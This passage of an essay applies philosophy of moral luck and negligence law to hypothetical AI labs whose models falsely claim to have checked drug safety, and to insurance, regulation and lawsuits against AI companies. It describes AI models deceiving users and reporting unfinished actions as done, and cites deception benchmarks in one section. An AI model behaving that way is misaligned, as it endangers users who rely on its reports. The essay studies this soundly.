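Waldron complains that Fate's bill is out of all proportion to his fault, and that Fortune pays nothing for the same fault. The first complaint is much weaker for Lab A. If a glance like Fate's has a one in 10 million chance of causing a $5 million injury, the expected cost of the glance is 50 cents, and Fate has to pay 10 million times as much. Lab A's carelessness had an expected harm of one serious injury. If such an injury costs $10 million, Lab A's bill equals the expected cost of its carelessness. The second complaint still applies in full, because Lab B pays nothing.

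### Redress for a victim and penalties for a risk

In *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck*, Zipursky (2008) replies that this difference is puzzling only if we think of a negligence suit as a penalty for careless conduct. He distinguishes a duty not to injure people from a duty not to act in ways likely to injure them. A driver who speeds through a town breaks the second duty, and the state can fine him even if the streets are empty. If he injures a cyclist, he also breaks the first duty, and the cyclist can sue him.

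On Zipursky's account, a lawsuit is a way for a victim to act against the person who wronged her. The state discourages revenge, so it gives victims a court to go to instead. It has no reason to let someone sue a defendant who hasn't injured her. Lab A's user therefore has a claim that no user of Lab B has, even if Lab A was no more careless than Lab B.

The account also explains why damages are a poor measure of blame. Zipursky says they normally aim to make the victim whole, so their size depends mainly on her loss. The thin skull rule is easier to accept on this view, because Lab A's user needs treatment for the kidneys she has, and it would be odd to award her only what a healthier woman would need.

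Zipursky goes further and defends resultant moral luck. He imagines asking a houseguest not to put a handmade bowl in the dishwasher. The guest forgets and puts it in. In one version, the bowl cracks. In another, a power cut stops the machine and the bowl survives. The guest is equally forgetful in both versions, but he breaks the bowl only in the first. Zipursky concludes that blameworthiness has two dimensions. One depends on how much fault a person's conduct expresses, and the other on whether a bad event counts as that person's own action. He thinks the guest who breaks the bowl is properly open to more blame.

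A judge can accept Zipursky's account of lawsuits without accepting this further step. The owner of the intact bowl may be annoyed with his guest, but he has no damage to complain about. The guest who broke the bowl has something to apologise for and perhaps to repair, and he is to blame for more things. That may widen the scope of his responsibility without increasing its degree.

The law could let people sue over risk alone, but Zipursky and his co-author John Goldberg see serious practical and moral problems with that. One practical problem might be the number of lawsuits, given 20,000 serious deceptions at each lab.

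### Punishment as a lottery

In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis asks why criminal law, too, gives results so much weight. He describes Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy. They are equally wicked and equally dangerous, but Dee kills his enemy and Dum misses. The court puts Dee to death and gives Dum a short prison sentence.

One defence of this practice is that a successful attempt to kill was probably more wholehearted than a failed one. Lewis objects that success is very unreliable evidence of this. If older criminals turned out to be more wholehearted than younger ones, punishing people by age might be more accurate than punishing them by success, but nobody would call it just.

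Lewis's own proposal starts with an open lottery. A criminal who exposed his victim to an 80% risk of death draws a straw from a bundle of ten, eight of them short, and dies if he draws a short one. Lewis then changes this procedure one step at a time:

1. An official draws the straws in secret before the trial.
2. The official announces the result of the draw at once.
3. Criminals who win the lottery get a short prison sentence, so that everyone takes the trial seriously.
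4. The official replaces the straws with a re-enactment of the crime, and the criminal loses if the stand-in victim dies.
5. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment.

The last step gives us the present system, in which the criminal dies if his victim died and gets a short sentence if his victim lived. Lewis claims that none of these changes makes the procedure any less just, so the present system is as just or unjust as the open lottery. In one sense, Dee and Dum get the same punishment, since each faces a risk equal to the one he imposed. Dee's death doesn't show that he was guiltier, any more than drawing a short straw would have.

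People often treat lotteries as fair, for example when several people have equal claims to something that can't be divided. But Dee and Dum deserve the same punishment, and only one of them is executed. Lewis thinks the defender of the lottery has the stronger argument. He also thinks the lottery is probably unjust, though he admits he can't explain why.

Baker (2008) reports in *Liability Insurance, Moral Luck, and Auto Accidents* that Waldron applies Lewis's idea to negligence. Fate and Fortune are equal in that both enter the same liability lottery, although Waldron is barely satisfied with this answer. It seems more convincing for lawsuits than for executions, because Dee's death does nothing for his victim, whereas Lab A's money pays for treatment that somebody needs because of the same injury that made the lab liable.

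### The two labs' expected bills

Suppose each serious injury costs a lab $10 million in damages. Each lab has an expected harm of one injury, so its expected bill before release is $10 million. The actual bills will probably differ. The probability that exactly one lab pays is about 0.47, and the probability that both pay is about 0.40. Otherwise neither pays anything. In the running example, Lab A pays $10 million and Lab B pays nothing.

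The threat of lawsuits gives both labs the same reason to be careful. If better testing would halve the number of deceptions, it would cut each lab's expected bill by $5 million, so testing would be worth up to that amount to either lab. A purely self-interested company would make the same decision if, instead of lawsuits, it faced a guaranteed $10 million fine that fell in proportion to the risk.

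These figures assume that every victim sues and collects the full amount. In practice, the expected bill can be much lower:

| What happens after an injury | Lab's expected bill |
|---|---|
| Every victim sues and collects $10 million | $10 million |
| Every victim sues and settles for $4 million | $4 million |
| Every victim sues, but the lab has only $2 million to pay all claims | $1.3 million |
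| One victim in ten sues and collects $10 million | $1 million |

If the same discount applied to both labs, both would have less reason to test, but the lottery would still be equal. It becomes unequal when the discounts differ. For example, a lab with expensive lawyers may settle for less than one that can't afford a long trial. A start-up with $2 million can't lose more than that, however many people its model injures, so it risks far less of its own money than an established company that exposes its users to the same risk.

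Victims who never sue create a worse problem, because their silence means that honesty costs a lab more than concealment. Suppose two labs' models each cause $10 million in injuries. Lab A searches its logs and tells every injured user what happened, and all of them sue. Lab B says nothing, and only one in ten of its injured users ever connects the injury with the model. Lab A can then expect to pay $10 million and Lab B only $1 million, even though Lab A did what it owed its victims.

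Insurance can remove much of the luck. Baker points out that nearly every US state requires drivers to have it, and that lucky drivers help to pay for the accidents of unlucky ones through their premiums. Careless drivers almost never pay victims out of their own pockets, he notes. The main exceptions are drunk drivers, wealthy people who bought too little insurance, and some drivers who cause death or very severe injury. Most claims end in a settlement without a formal admission of fault. Baker therefore objects that Waldron, who sets insurance aside, criticises a system of liability for car accidents that has never existed in practice.

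If each lab paid an insurer a little over $10 million, an injury would hardly change what they spent. But the insurer would probably raise Lab A's premium afterwards. Baker says that car insurance prices depend only loosely on how careless a driver is, partly because insurers can hardly observe carelessness. An insurer could observe a lab's carelessness more easily by sampling its model's conversations.

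Insurance for defendants does not reduce the role of luck for victims. *Accident Law for Egalitarians* objects that negligence law gives people different compensation for similar injuries. If a careful lab's model had caused another woman the same injury, she would get nothing. Whether to pay both women from a common fund is a question for the industry as a whole.

### Rules that apply without an injury

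The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against deceptive business practices before they harm anyone. Under its long-standing test, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead.

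If Lab A and Lab B both advertised that their models check facts before answering, the FTC could take the same action against both. It is less clear whether the FTC could treat each false report by a model as a deceptive claim by the company. In either case, the injury in intensive care isn't part of the test for deception. The agency usually starts by ordering a company to stop, and fines generally follow only if the company breaks the order or a specific rule.

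The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so a regulator could enforce it against a company with no known victims. But a careless developer may fall outside it, because a false report that results from a badly chosen reward is hardly a purposeful technique. A company that deliberately trained its chatbot to claim to be human, to keep lonely people talking to it, would be much closer to what the ban covers.

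California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty even if the breach causes no harm. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it wouldn't directly cover one false assurance about two medicines.

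These rules are closer to Zipursky's speeding fine than to the cyclist's lawsuit. They could treat Lab A and Lab B alike, but in practice an injury may still determine which lab gets investigated. Regulators have limited staff, and news coverage can influence which cases they pursue. If the FTC investigates Lab A because of the woman in intensive care and never investigates Lab B, only Lab A will face an order, even though the rule applied equally to both.

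### Cases against AI companies in late 2026

Several cases filed in the autumn of 2026 depend on injuries. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents people suing technology companies, announced three suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging negligence and product liability, among other things. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT that, according to the complaint, convinced him that life was suffering. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of manipulation by the chatbot made them psychotic. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count four such suits filed on 14 October, including one by James Gates.

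No court has decided whether these allegations by the plaintiffs' side are true. To win on negligence, the plaintiffs will have to prove that OpenAI was careless and that its carelessness caused their injuries. Causation may be difficult to prove when the injury allegedly resulted from months of conversation. A user who had similar conversations and came to no harm couldn't bring such a suit, even if OpenAI had been just as careless towards her.

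On the same day, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI separately. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The complaints also dispute a claim that ChatGPT is generally "trustworthy and reliable". They describe injuries and dangerous medical advice, but mostly as evidence that the claims were false. States generally don't need an injured plaintiff to sue for deception, so these cases are closer to the FTC's test than to the private suits.

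California sued OpenAI in November, after cybersecurity incidents. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's office alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, KSBY reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is roughly an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a community, so the state can sue over a danger to the public without representing any injured user.

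The FTC is at an earlier stage. On 14 October, it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible harm to consumers (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Curi's article, says each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The subpoenas seek evidence and don't show that either company broke the law. The marketing materials could matter even if the FTC finds no injured consumers, because a deception case would depend on what the companies told people.

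### What a verdict tells a moral judge

Suppose a jury finds that Lab A was negligent and awards its user $10 million. The finding is useful evidence about the lab's care, since a trial can force a company to produce documents that outsiders would not otherwise see. But jurors know about the injury, and hindsight may have affected their view of the risk. The $10 million measures the user's loss and is almost no evidence of how blameworthy Lab A is.

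Legal negligence is also a cruder category than blame. Herstein explains that courts hold people to the standard of a reasonable person and make few allowances for those who find it hard to meet. He quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that a clumsy man's slips are "no less troublesome to his neighbours" than slips caused by guilty neglect. An inexperienced lab that did its best and a lab that ignored its own engineers' warnings could both be negligent in law, though the second would deserve much more blame.

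If Lab A wins, anyone judging it morally needs to know why. The jury may have decided that the lab took reasonable care, which counts in its favour, or that the woman would have taken both tablets anyway, which does not make the lab any less careless. A settlement reveals even less, because a company may pay to avoid bad publicity or the cost of a trial.

Criminal verdicts, too, can accurately record results without measuring blame. Lamond, in *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck*, discusses Andrew Simester's view that the law should convict a successful killer of murder and an unsuccessful one of attempted murder, but that both deserve the same punishment if all else is equal. Like Zimmerman, Simester thinks the successful killer is culpable for more things but not more culpable.

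Some philosophers want the law to follow moral desert more closely. Herstein reports Enoch's argument that if luck doesn't affect a person's moral record, there is always some reason against letting it affect that person's legal position. Herstein replies that some legal differences barely affect anyone's interests, so the argument can't cover every case. A $10 million judgment does affect people's interests. But Enoch allows that other reasons can outweigh the unfairness, and an injured woman's need for treatment seems to be one such reason.

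No court will hear a negligence case against Lab B unless someone is hurt, so its clean legal record is no evidence that it took care. The verdict in Lab A's case may be better evidence about Lab B. If the jury found that skipping the tests for false reports was unreasonable, and Lab B skipped the same tests for the same reasons, the finding applies to Lab B too. If the jury found that Lab A had tested enough, Lab B probably had too.

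## Judging the whole industry

Other companies train chatbots in ways similar to Lab A's and may have cut the same tests. Once the injury is public, people who judge Lab A also have to decide what to think of those companies.

If there were ten labs exactly like Lab A, each with 200 million conversations a year and an expected harm of one serious injury, three or four of them would injure nobody in a typical year. If results don't affect blame, those lucky labs are as blameworthy as the labs that did injure someone. That could mean blaming the lucky labs more than people do now, or blaming the unlucky ones less.

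Joel Feinberg took this view of drink-driving in a 1970 essay that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* discusses. In his example, everyone in a group drives home drunk, but only some hurt anyone. He wrote that a driver who causes an injury is guilty of more than the rest, but "it does not necessarily follow that he is more guilty".

If results affect blame, the unlucky labs deserve more of it, but the others are still to blame for taking the risk. Suppose again that each lab deserves 8 units of blame for its carelessness and that each injury adds 4. A lab with three injuries deserves 20 units, and a lab with none still deserves 8. Together, the ten labs deserve 80 units for carelessness and, on average, 40 for injuries. So even someone who believes in resultant moral luck should attribute two thirds of the blame to the carelessness that all ten labs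 shared.

### Chance in one lab and in ten

The probability that a single lab injures nobody is 0.37. The probability that no lab injures anybody is 0.14 for two labs, about 1 in 150 for five, and about 1 in 22,000 for ten. One lab with 2 billion conversations would have the same probability as the ten labs, because only the total number of conversations matters. With that many conversations, luck determines which labs injure someone but has almost no effect on whether anyone is injured.

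The total also becomes steadier, relative to its size, as labs are added. One lab's count averages one, and chance typically moves it up or down by one. Chance moves the total for ten labs by about 3, or a third, and the total for a hundred labs by about 10, or a tenth.

Individual labs' records still vary as much as ever. Among ten identical labs, there is a 57% chance that at least one has three or more injuries in a year. Newspapers could easily call that lab the most dangerous, even though all ten are equally dangerous.

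These figures would change if injuries came in clusters, which can span several companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems, warns that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so one defect could cause losses in many places at once. If all ten labs had trained on the same faulty data, the same false claim about a popular medicine might injure users of every lab's models. Suppose each harmful episode injured ten people. The industry would still average ten injuries a year, but it would have a 37% chance of a year with none and a 5% chance of three such years in a row. All the labs could then be lucky at the same time, and comparing them would reveal nothing.

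### Five labs of different sizes

Real companies also differ greatly in size. The five labs below are equally careless, meaning that every conversation with their models carries the same risk.

| Conversations a year | Expected serious injuries | Probability of no injury | Expected deceptions in a sample of 1 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 10 | about 1 in 22,000 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 5 | about 1 in 150 | 100 |
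| 600 million | 3 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 280 million | 1.4 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 120 million | 0.6 | 0.55 | 100 |

The smallest lab will probably have a clean record, and the largest almost certainly won't. A regulator who counts injuries therefore rewards labs for being small, and may even punish them for being careful. A sixth lab that had 3 billion conversations but deceived users only a fifth as often as the others would be expected to injure 3 people, and there is about an 85% chance that it would injure more people than the smallest careless lab.

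Dividing injuries by conversations works badly for small labs. The smallest lab usually has no injuries and looks perfectly safe, but a single injury makes its rate 1.7 times the rate expected from its practices. The largest lab would need 17 injuries to look as bad, and the probability of that is about 3%. A ranking by injury rate would tend to put the smallest lab at the top or the bottom, though it is no different from the rest. It would also put that lab ahead of the careful sixth lab slightly more than half the time.

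Measured deception rates are much better for telling labs apart. As in the earlier auditor example, samples of a million conversations would easily distinguish the careful lab from the other five.

### Measuring deception in real models

Real companies are hard to judge because a developer doesn't have a single deception rate. *Four Bridges* (2026) measured deception in a game played by several AI models, with 49 runs for each model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was deceptive in 90% of its runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 were deceptive in every run, and its Claude Sonnet 5 in 59%.

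Results also depend on the task. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a software development test, separates active from passive deception. GPT-5.5 deceived in 2.5% of the active tasks and 44% of the passive ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 deceived in 3% of the active tasks and none of the passive ones. Anthropic's models therefore did very badly on one of these tests and very well on the other, although the tests used different versions of the models. In the long tasks of *DecepEval* (2026), Grok 4.5 deceived much less than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 under neutral conditions, but more than either when the test gave the models an inducement to deceive.

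*AgentDecept* (2026) comes closest to Lab A's problem. It tested AI agents with tools under pressure, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deception. One suggested explanation is that models with high rates are more likely to report unfinished actions as successes, much as Lab A's model reported checks it had never made.

A company that could choose its own test could probably find one that made it look honest. These benchmarks also don't measure how often the models mislead real users. A regulator could compare developers better by auditing real conversations of the same kind, such as questions about medicines. The benchmark results differ widely, so real developers may not be as alike as the invented ones.

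### Size as a reason for more blame

The five labs took the same care per conversation, but they may not be equally blameworthy. Suppose a $1 million test would have halved each lab's rate of deception. It would have prevented five injuries a year at the largest lab, at $200,000 per injury, and 0.3 a year at the smallest, at over $3 million per injury. Skipping the test therefore shows much more indifference at the largest lab. Someone who thinks results are irrelevant to blame can accept this, because each lab could have calculated these figures before release.

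A lab isn't at fault just for being large. The careful sixth lab has five times the expected harm of the smallest careless one, yet it may have done everything anyone could reasonably ask. Blame also doesn't have to rise in proportion to expected harm. The largest of the five labs can expect to injure about 17 times as many people as the smallest, but it also helps far more people, and it would be odd to call its staff 17 times as blameworthy.

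Popularity depends partly on luck too. A lab might plan for 120 million conversations and get 2 billion because a celebrity recommended its app. The fair way to judge its original decision is by the use it could reasonably have expected. Once it sees the real numbers, though, it can test again or limit new sign-ups, and if it does neither, it has chosen the larger risk. Conversely, a lab that prepared carelessly for 2 billion conversations but attracted only 120 million was willing to endanger far more people than it did.

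### Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin on self-driving cars

The question of how to treat many people who run similar risks came up earlier with self-driving cars. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) ask who should be held responsible for crashes if such cars become safer than the average human driver but still sometimes kill people.

They first consider the manufacturers. Full liability might make the cars too risky to develop, which would lead to more deaths. Complete immunity would remove a reason to make the cars safer. They would not protect a company from liability if it knowingly sells a dangerous car because the repair is too expensive, as in the Ford Pinto case.

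The philosopher Patrick Lin worried that even if self-driving cars were safer, they would trade some lives for others. If they halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, they might do so by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 who would otherwise have lived. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin answer that the decision should be judged by each person's risk at the time it is made. If a friend advises you to fly because it is safer than going by boat, the advice is good even if the plane crashes. The cars are in everyone's interest as long as they don't raise the risk for some identifiable group.

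Another option is to make the person in the car responsible for watching the road and intervening. Human drivers in Germany had an accident that injured someone about once every 1.46 million kilometres, and an idle passenger could hardly stay alert for accidents even rarer than that. If he never had a real chance to prevent the crash, officially blaming him for inattention would be a kind of defamation.

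That leaves holding users responsible for having taken the risk of using a car at all. One version puts the whole burden on whoever is in the car that crashes, though that person did nothing different from any other user. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think this would make sense only if moral luck were real, and they offer an objection to moral luck:

1. On Nagel's view, luck in results makes no difference to the blame of a driver who is entirely without fault, but a great difference once he is at fault.
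2. Careful driving reduces the risk to other people but never removes it, and every driver knows this.
3. So no driver who hits someone is ever absolutely without fault.
4. Nagel's view would therefore expose even the most careful drivers to moral luck, which hardly anyone accepts.

They trace the problem to the idea of a sharp line between innocence and guilt. Conduct runs along a continuum from perfectly right to outrageously wrong. They argue that it would be absurd if chance counted for nothing at one end but for a tremendous amount after the slightest step away from it.

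The third step is doubtful because imposing a risk isn't the same as being at fault. Even a driver who takes every reasonable precaution imposes some risk. But the objection doesn't need that step, because the boundary of reasonable care is itself blurred. As with Kant's rule, a single day of testing could determine whether an injury added a great deal of blame or none.

A believer in moral luck can avoid the jump by letting results count in proportion to fault. For example, each injury might add half the blame deserved for the carelessness itself, so a slightly negligent lab would get only slightly more blame for an injury. Under this rule, if a driver deserves 0.1 units of blame for glancing at the radio, a driver whose glance kills a cyclist deserves 0.15. This gives up much of the view's appeal, because people who want results to matter usually want them to matter more than that. Believers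 in moral luck must therefore choose between an arbitrary jump and a rather small effect, though the objection doesn't refute their view.

### Sharing the cost of injuries

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin prefer to make all users of self-driving cars share the cost of accidents, through a tax or compulsory insurance that might depend partly on miles driven. Users should share the cost because they take part in a practice that endangers others, even though they have done nothing blameworthy.

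AI developers could set up a similar fund and pay into it in proportion to their number of conversations. If each serious injury costs $10 million, the five labs in the table cause an average of $200 million of harm a year, or 5 cents per conversation. The largest lab would pay $100 million a year and the smallest $6 million. The fund could also pay people injured by a careful lab's model, who get nothing under negligence law.

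Lab B would also have to contribute, and rightly, because it ran the same risk as Lab A. Each lab would pay for its risk every year instead of entering the liability lottery, an idea Waldron took from Lewis. Careful developers would contribute without anyone accusing them of anything. In *Collective Responsibility* (1987), her reply to Feinberg, Hannah Arendt agreed that people can be liable for things they haven't done, but insisted that they can't be guilty of them.

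The comparison with cars fails because developers can change their models, while users of well-maintained self-driving cars can't change how the cars drive and run much the same risk per mile. A fund that charges by the conversation gives developers little reason to make their models safer. Suppose the second-largest lab spends $20 million and cuts its deceptions by four fifths. Its expected injuries fall from five to one, which saves the victims and the fund $40 million. The charge drops from 5 cents to 4 cents per conversation for every lab, so this lab's bill falls by only $10 million, from $50 million to $40 million. Its careless competitors save the other $30 million.

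If payments depended on each lab's measured risk instead, its bill would fall from $50 million to $10 million, and the testing would easily pay for itself. Trout and colleagues similarly recommend that insurers set prices using performance test results. The choice of test matters a great deal, because a bad one would reward developers for good scores even if their models misled just as many people.

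*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) discusses moral hazard, the problem that insured companies have less reason to be careful. An insurer can respond by pricing each customer's risk individually, making the company bear part of every loss, monitoring its conduct, or refusing claims after gross negligence. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects insurance to improve safety most for catastrophes, and much less for small risks and accidents involving a company's product, where companies already face market pressure as well as the threat of lawsuits. On this view, insurance would probably do less to prevent an injury like the one at Lab A than to prevent a catastrophe.

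Some proposals go further for catastrophes. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage so that they have a reason to watch each other. Trout and colleagues suggest that developers could jointly own a non-profit insurer, and they point to the American system for nuclear accidents. In that system, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs both. Because one plant's accident can cost every other operator money, operators have a financial reason to care whether their competitors are careful.

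A fund could also make people less inclined to blame anyone. A developer that has paid its premium may feel it has already met its responsibility for an injury, and the public may agree. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, points out that paying for an injury is different from deserving blame for it. So after compensating the injured user, the fund should still find out what the developer did, publish its findings and recover the money from the developer if it was negligent. Trout and colleagues warn that companies bury the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating evidence against themselves, and want insurers to encourage or require a structured report before settling a major claim. The developer would still owe the woman an explanation, which no fund can give on its behalf.

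### Making one company the scapegoat

The company with the worst record in an industry may well deserve blame, but it becomes a scapegoat when people treat it as the exception and stop looking at the others. If a regulator shuts down the unluckiest of ten equally careless labs and its users move to the other nine, the expected number of injuries the next year stays the same.

The number of lawsuits injured users have filed against OpenAI depends on how many people use its products as well as how careful it was, so it is a poor basis for ranking OpenAI against smaller companies.

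Blame can also fall on an individual. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator bears too much of the responsibility for a machine's failure. A pharmacist who missed the false assurance, or the engineer who signed the release form, could be blamed this way while the executives who cut the testing budget avoid public attention.

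People can make the opposite mistake if they attribute the injury to chance. Sand and Copeland (2020), in *Luck as a challenge for the responsible governance of science and technology*, observe that when a falling roof tile hits a pedestrian, people look for someone to hold accountable, but tend to lose interest once they learn it was bad luck. But if every landlord in the street had neglected his roof, luck would explain only who was hit and by whose tile, not why there were loose tiles all along the street.

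### The excuse that everyone did it

A developer may say that it tested as much as its competitors did. This is relevant evidence, because if no lab ran a certain test, perhaps nobody knew how to, or it cost far more than it was worth. But a judge has to check whether that was so. All the labs may have skipped a cheap and well-known test for the same bad reason, and each would still be at fault, just as each of Feinberg's drunk drivers is at fault however many others drive drunk.

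Each lab's blame also does not shrink as more labs join in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Zimmerman's example of a group of people who push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. If each person's responsibility depended on his share of the pushing, they could all reduce theirs by recruiting more people. Zimmerman avoids this by holding every participant fully responsible, except for someone like a teenager who was coerced into joining. The labs have even less of an excuse than the people on the cliff, since each lab released its own model to its own users, who would have been in just as much danger if the other labs had never existed.

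The excuse is more respectable when it appeals to competition. If a lab had delayed its release to run more tests, its users might have gone to an equally careless rival and been no safer. This weakens the case for a long delay by one company alone. But it doesn't excuse a lab for failing to fix a model that was already in use and falsely reported checks, because a fix would have protected every user who stayed.

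### What an unorganised group can be responsible for

People often blame "the AI industry", which can be a way of blaming nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* explains that collective responsibility, in the strict sense, means that a group is to blame for what it did as a group. A company can act as a group because it has procedures for making decisions, but ten competing companies share no such procedures. Peter French calls a loose collection of this kind an aggregate, and any blame for an aggregate belongs to its members individually.

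Even so, Virginia Held argued in 1970 that a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to organise. In one of her examples, three passers-by find a man with a bleeding leg trapped in a collapsed building. They can't agree on what to do first, so they do nothing. Held blames the three as a collection for not finding a way to decide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this puzzling, since the man needed one sensible person to take the initiative, and any of the three could have done so.

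Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, discusses a harder case. A bully is beating someone on an underground train, and it would take two passengers to stop him. One passenger calls the police and asks the others for help, but they all look away. The passengers, including her, failed to act together, yet she did nothing wrong. She seems to be a counterexample to Held's claim that if a collection is responsible for a failure, every member is responsible to some degree. Schmid concludes that the failure can still belong to all of them if they were jointly aware of what they ought to do, while the blame falls on those who refused to help.

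Most of what went wrong at the ten labs came from each lab's own carelessness. Each could have tested its own model without help, so each is to blame for its own failure. Collective responsibility covers only what the labs could not do alone, such as pooling injury records, warning each other about faulty shared data, or agreeing not to release any model until it passes a certain test. If one lab proposed such an agreement and the rest ignored it, that lab isn't to blame for the lack of an agreement, though it is still to blame if it then released an untested model.

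Climate change raises a similar problem. In their chapter of *Risk and Responsibility in Context*, edited by Placani and Broadhead, Van de Poel and Sand call it "eccentric" to hold every individual responsible for all of climate change. But they think individuals have some obligations, such as helping to bring about collective agreements. A small AI developer is in much the same position, since it can support a common testing standard but can't impose one.

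The largest developers can do more. Of the 20 serious injuries expected from the five labs in the table, 18 come from the three biggest. Those three could address 90% of the danger by agreeing among themselves, just as two passengers would have been enough to stop the bully. The three labs therefore can't excuse inaction by saying they were waiting for the whole industry to organise.
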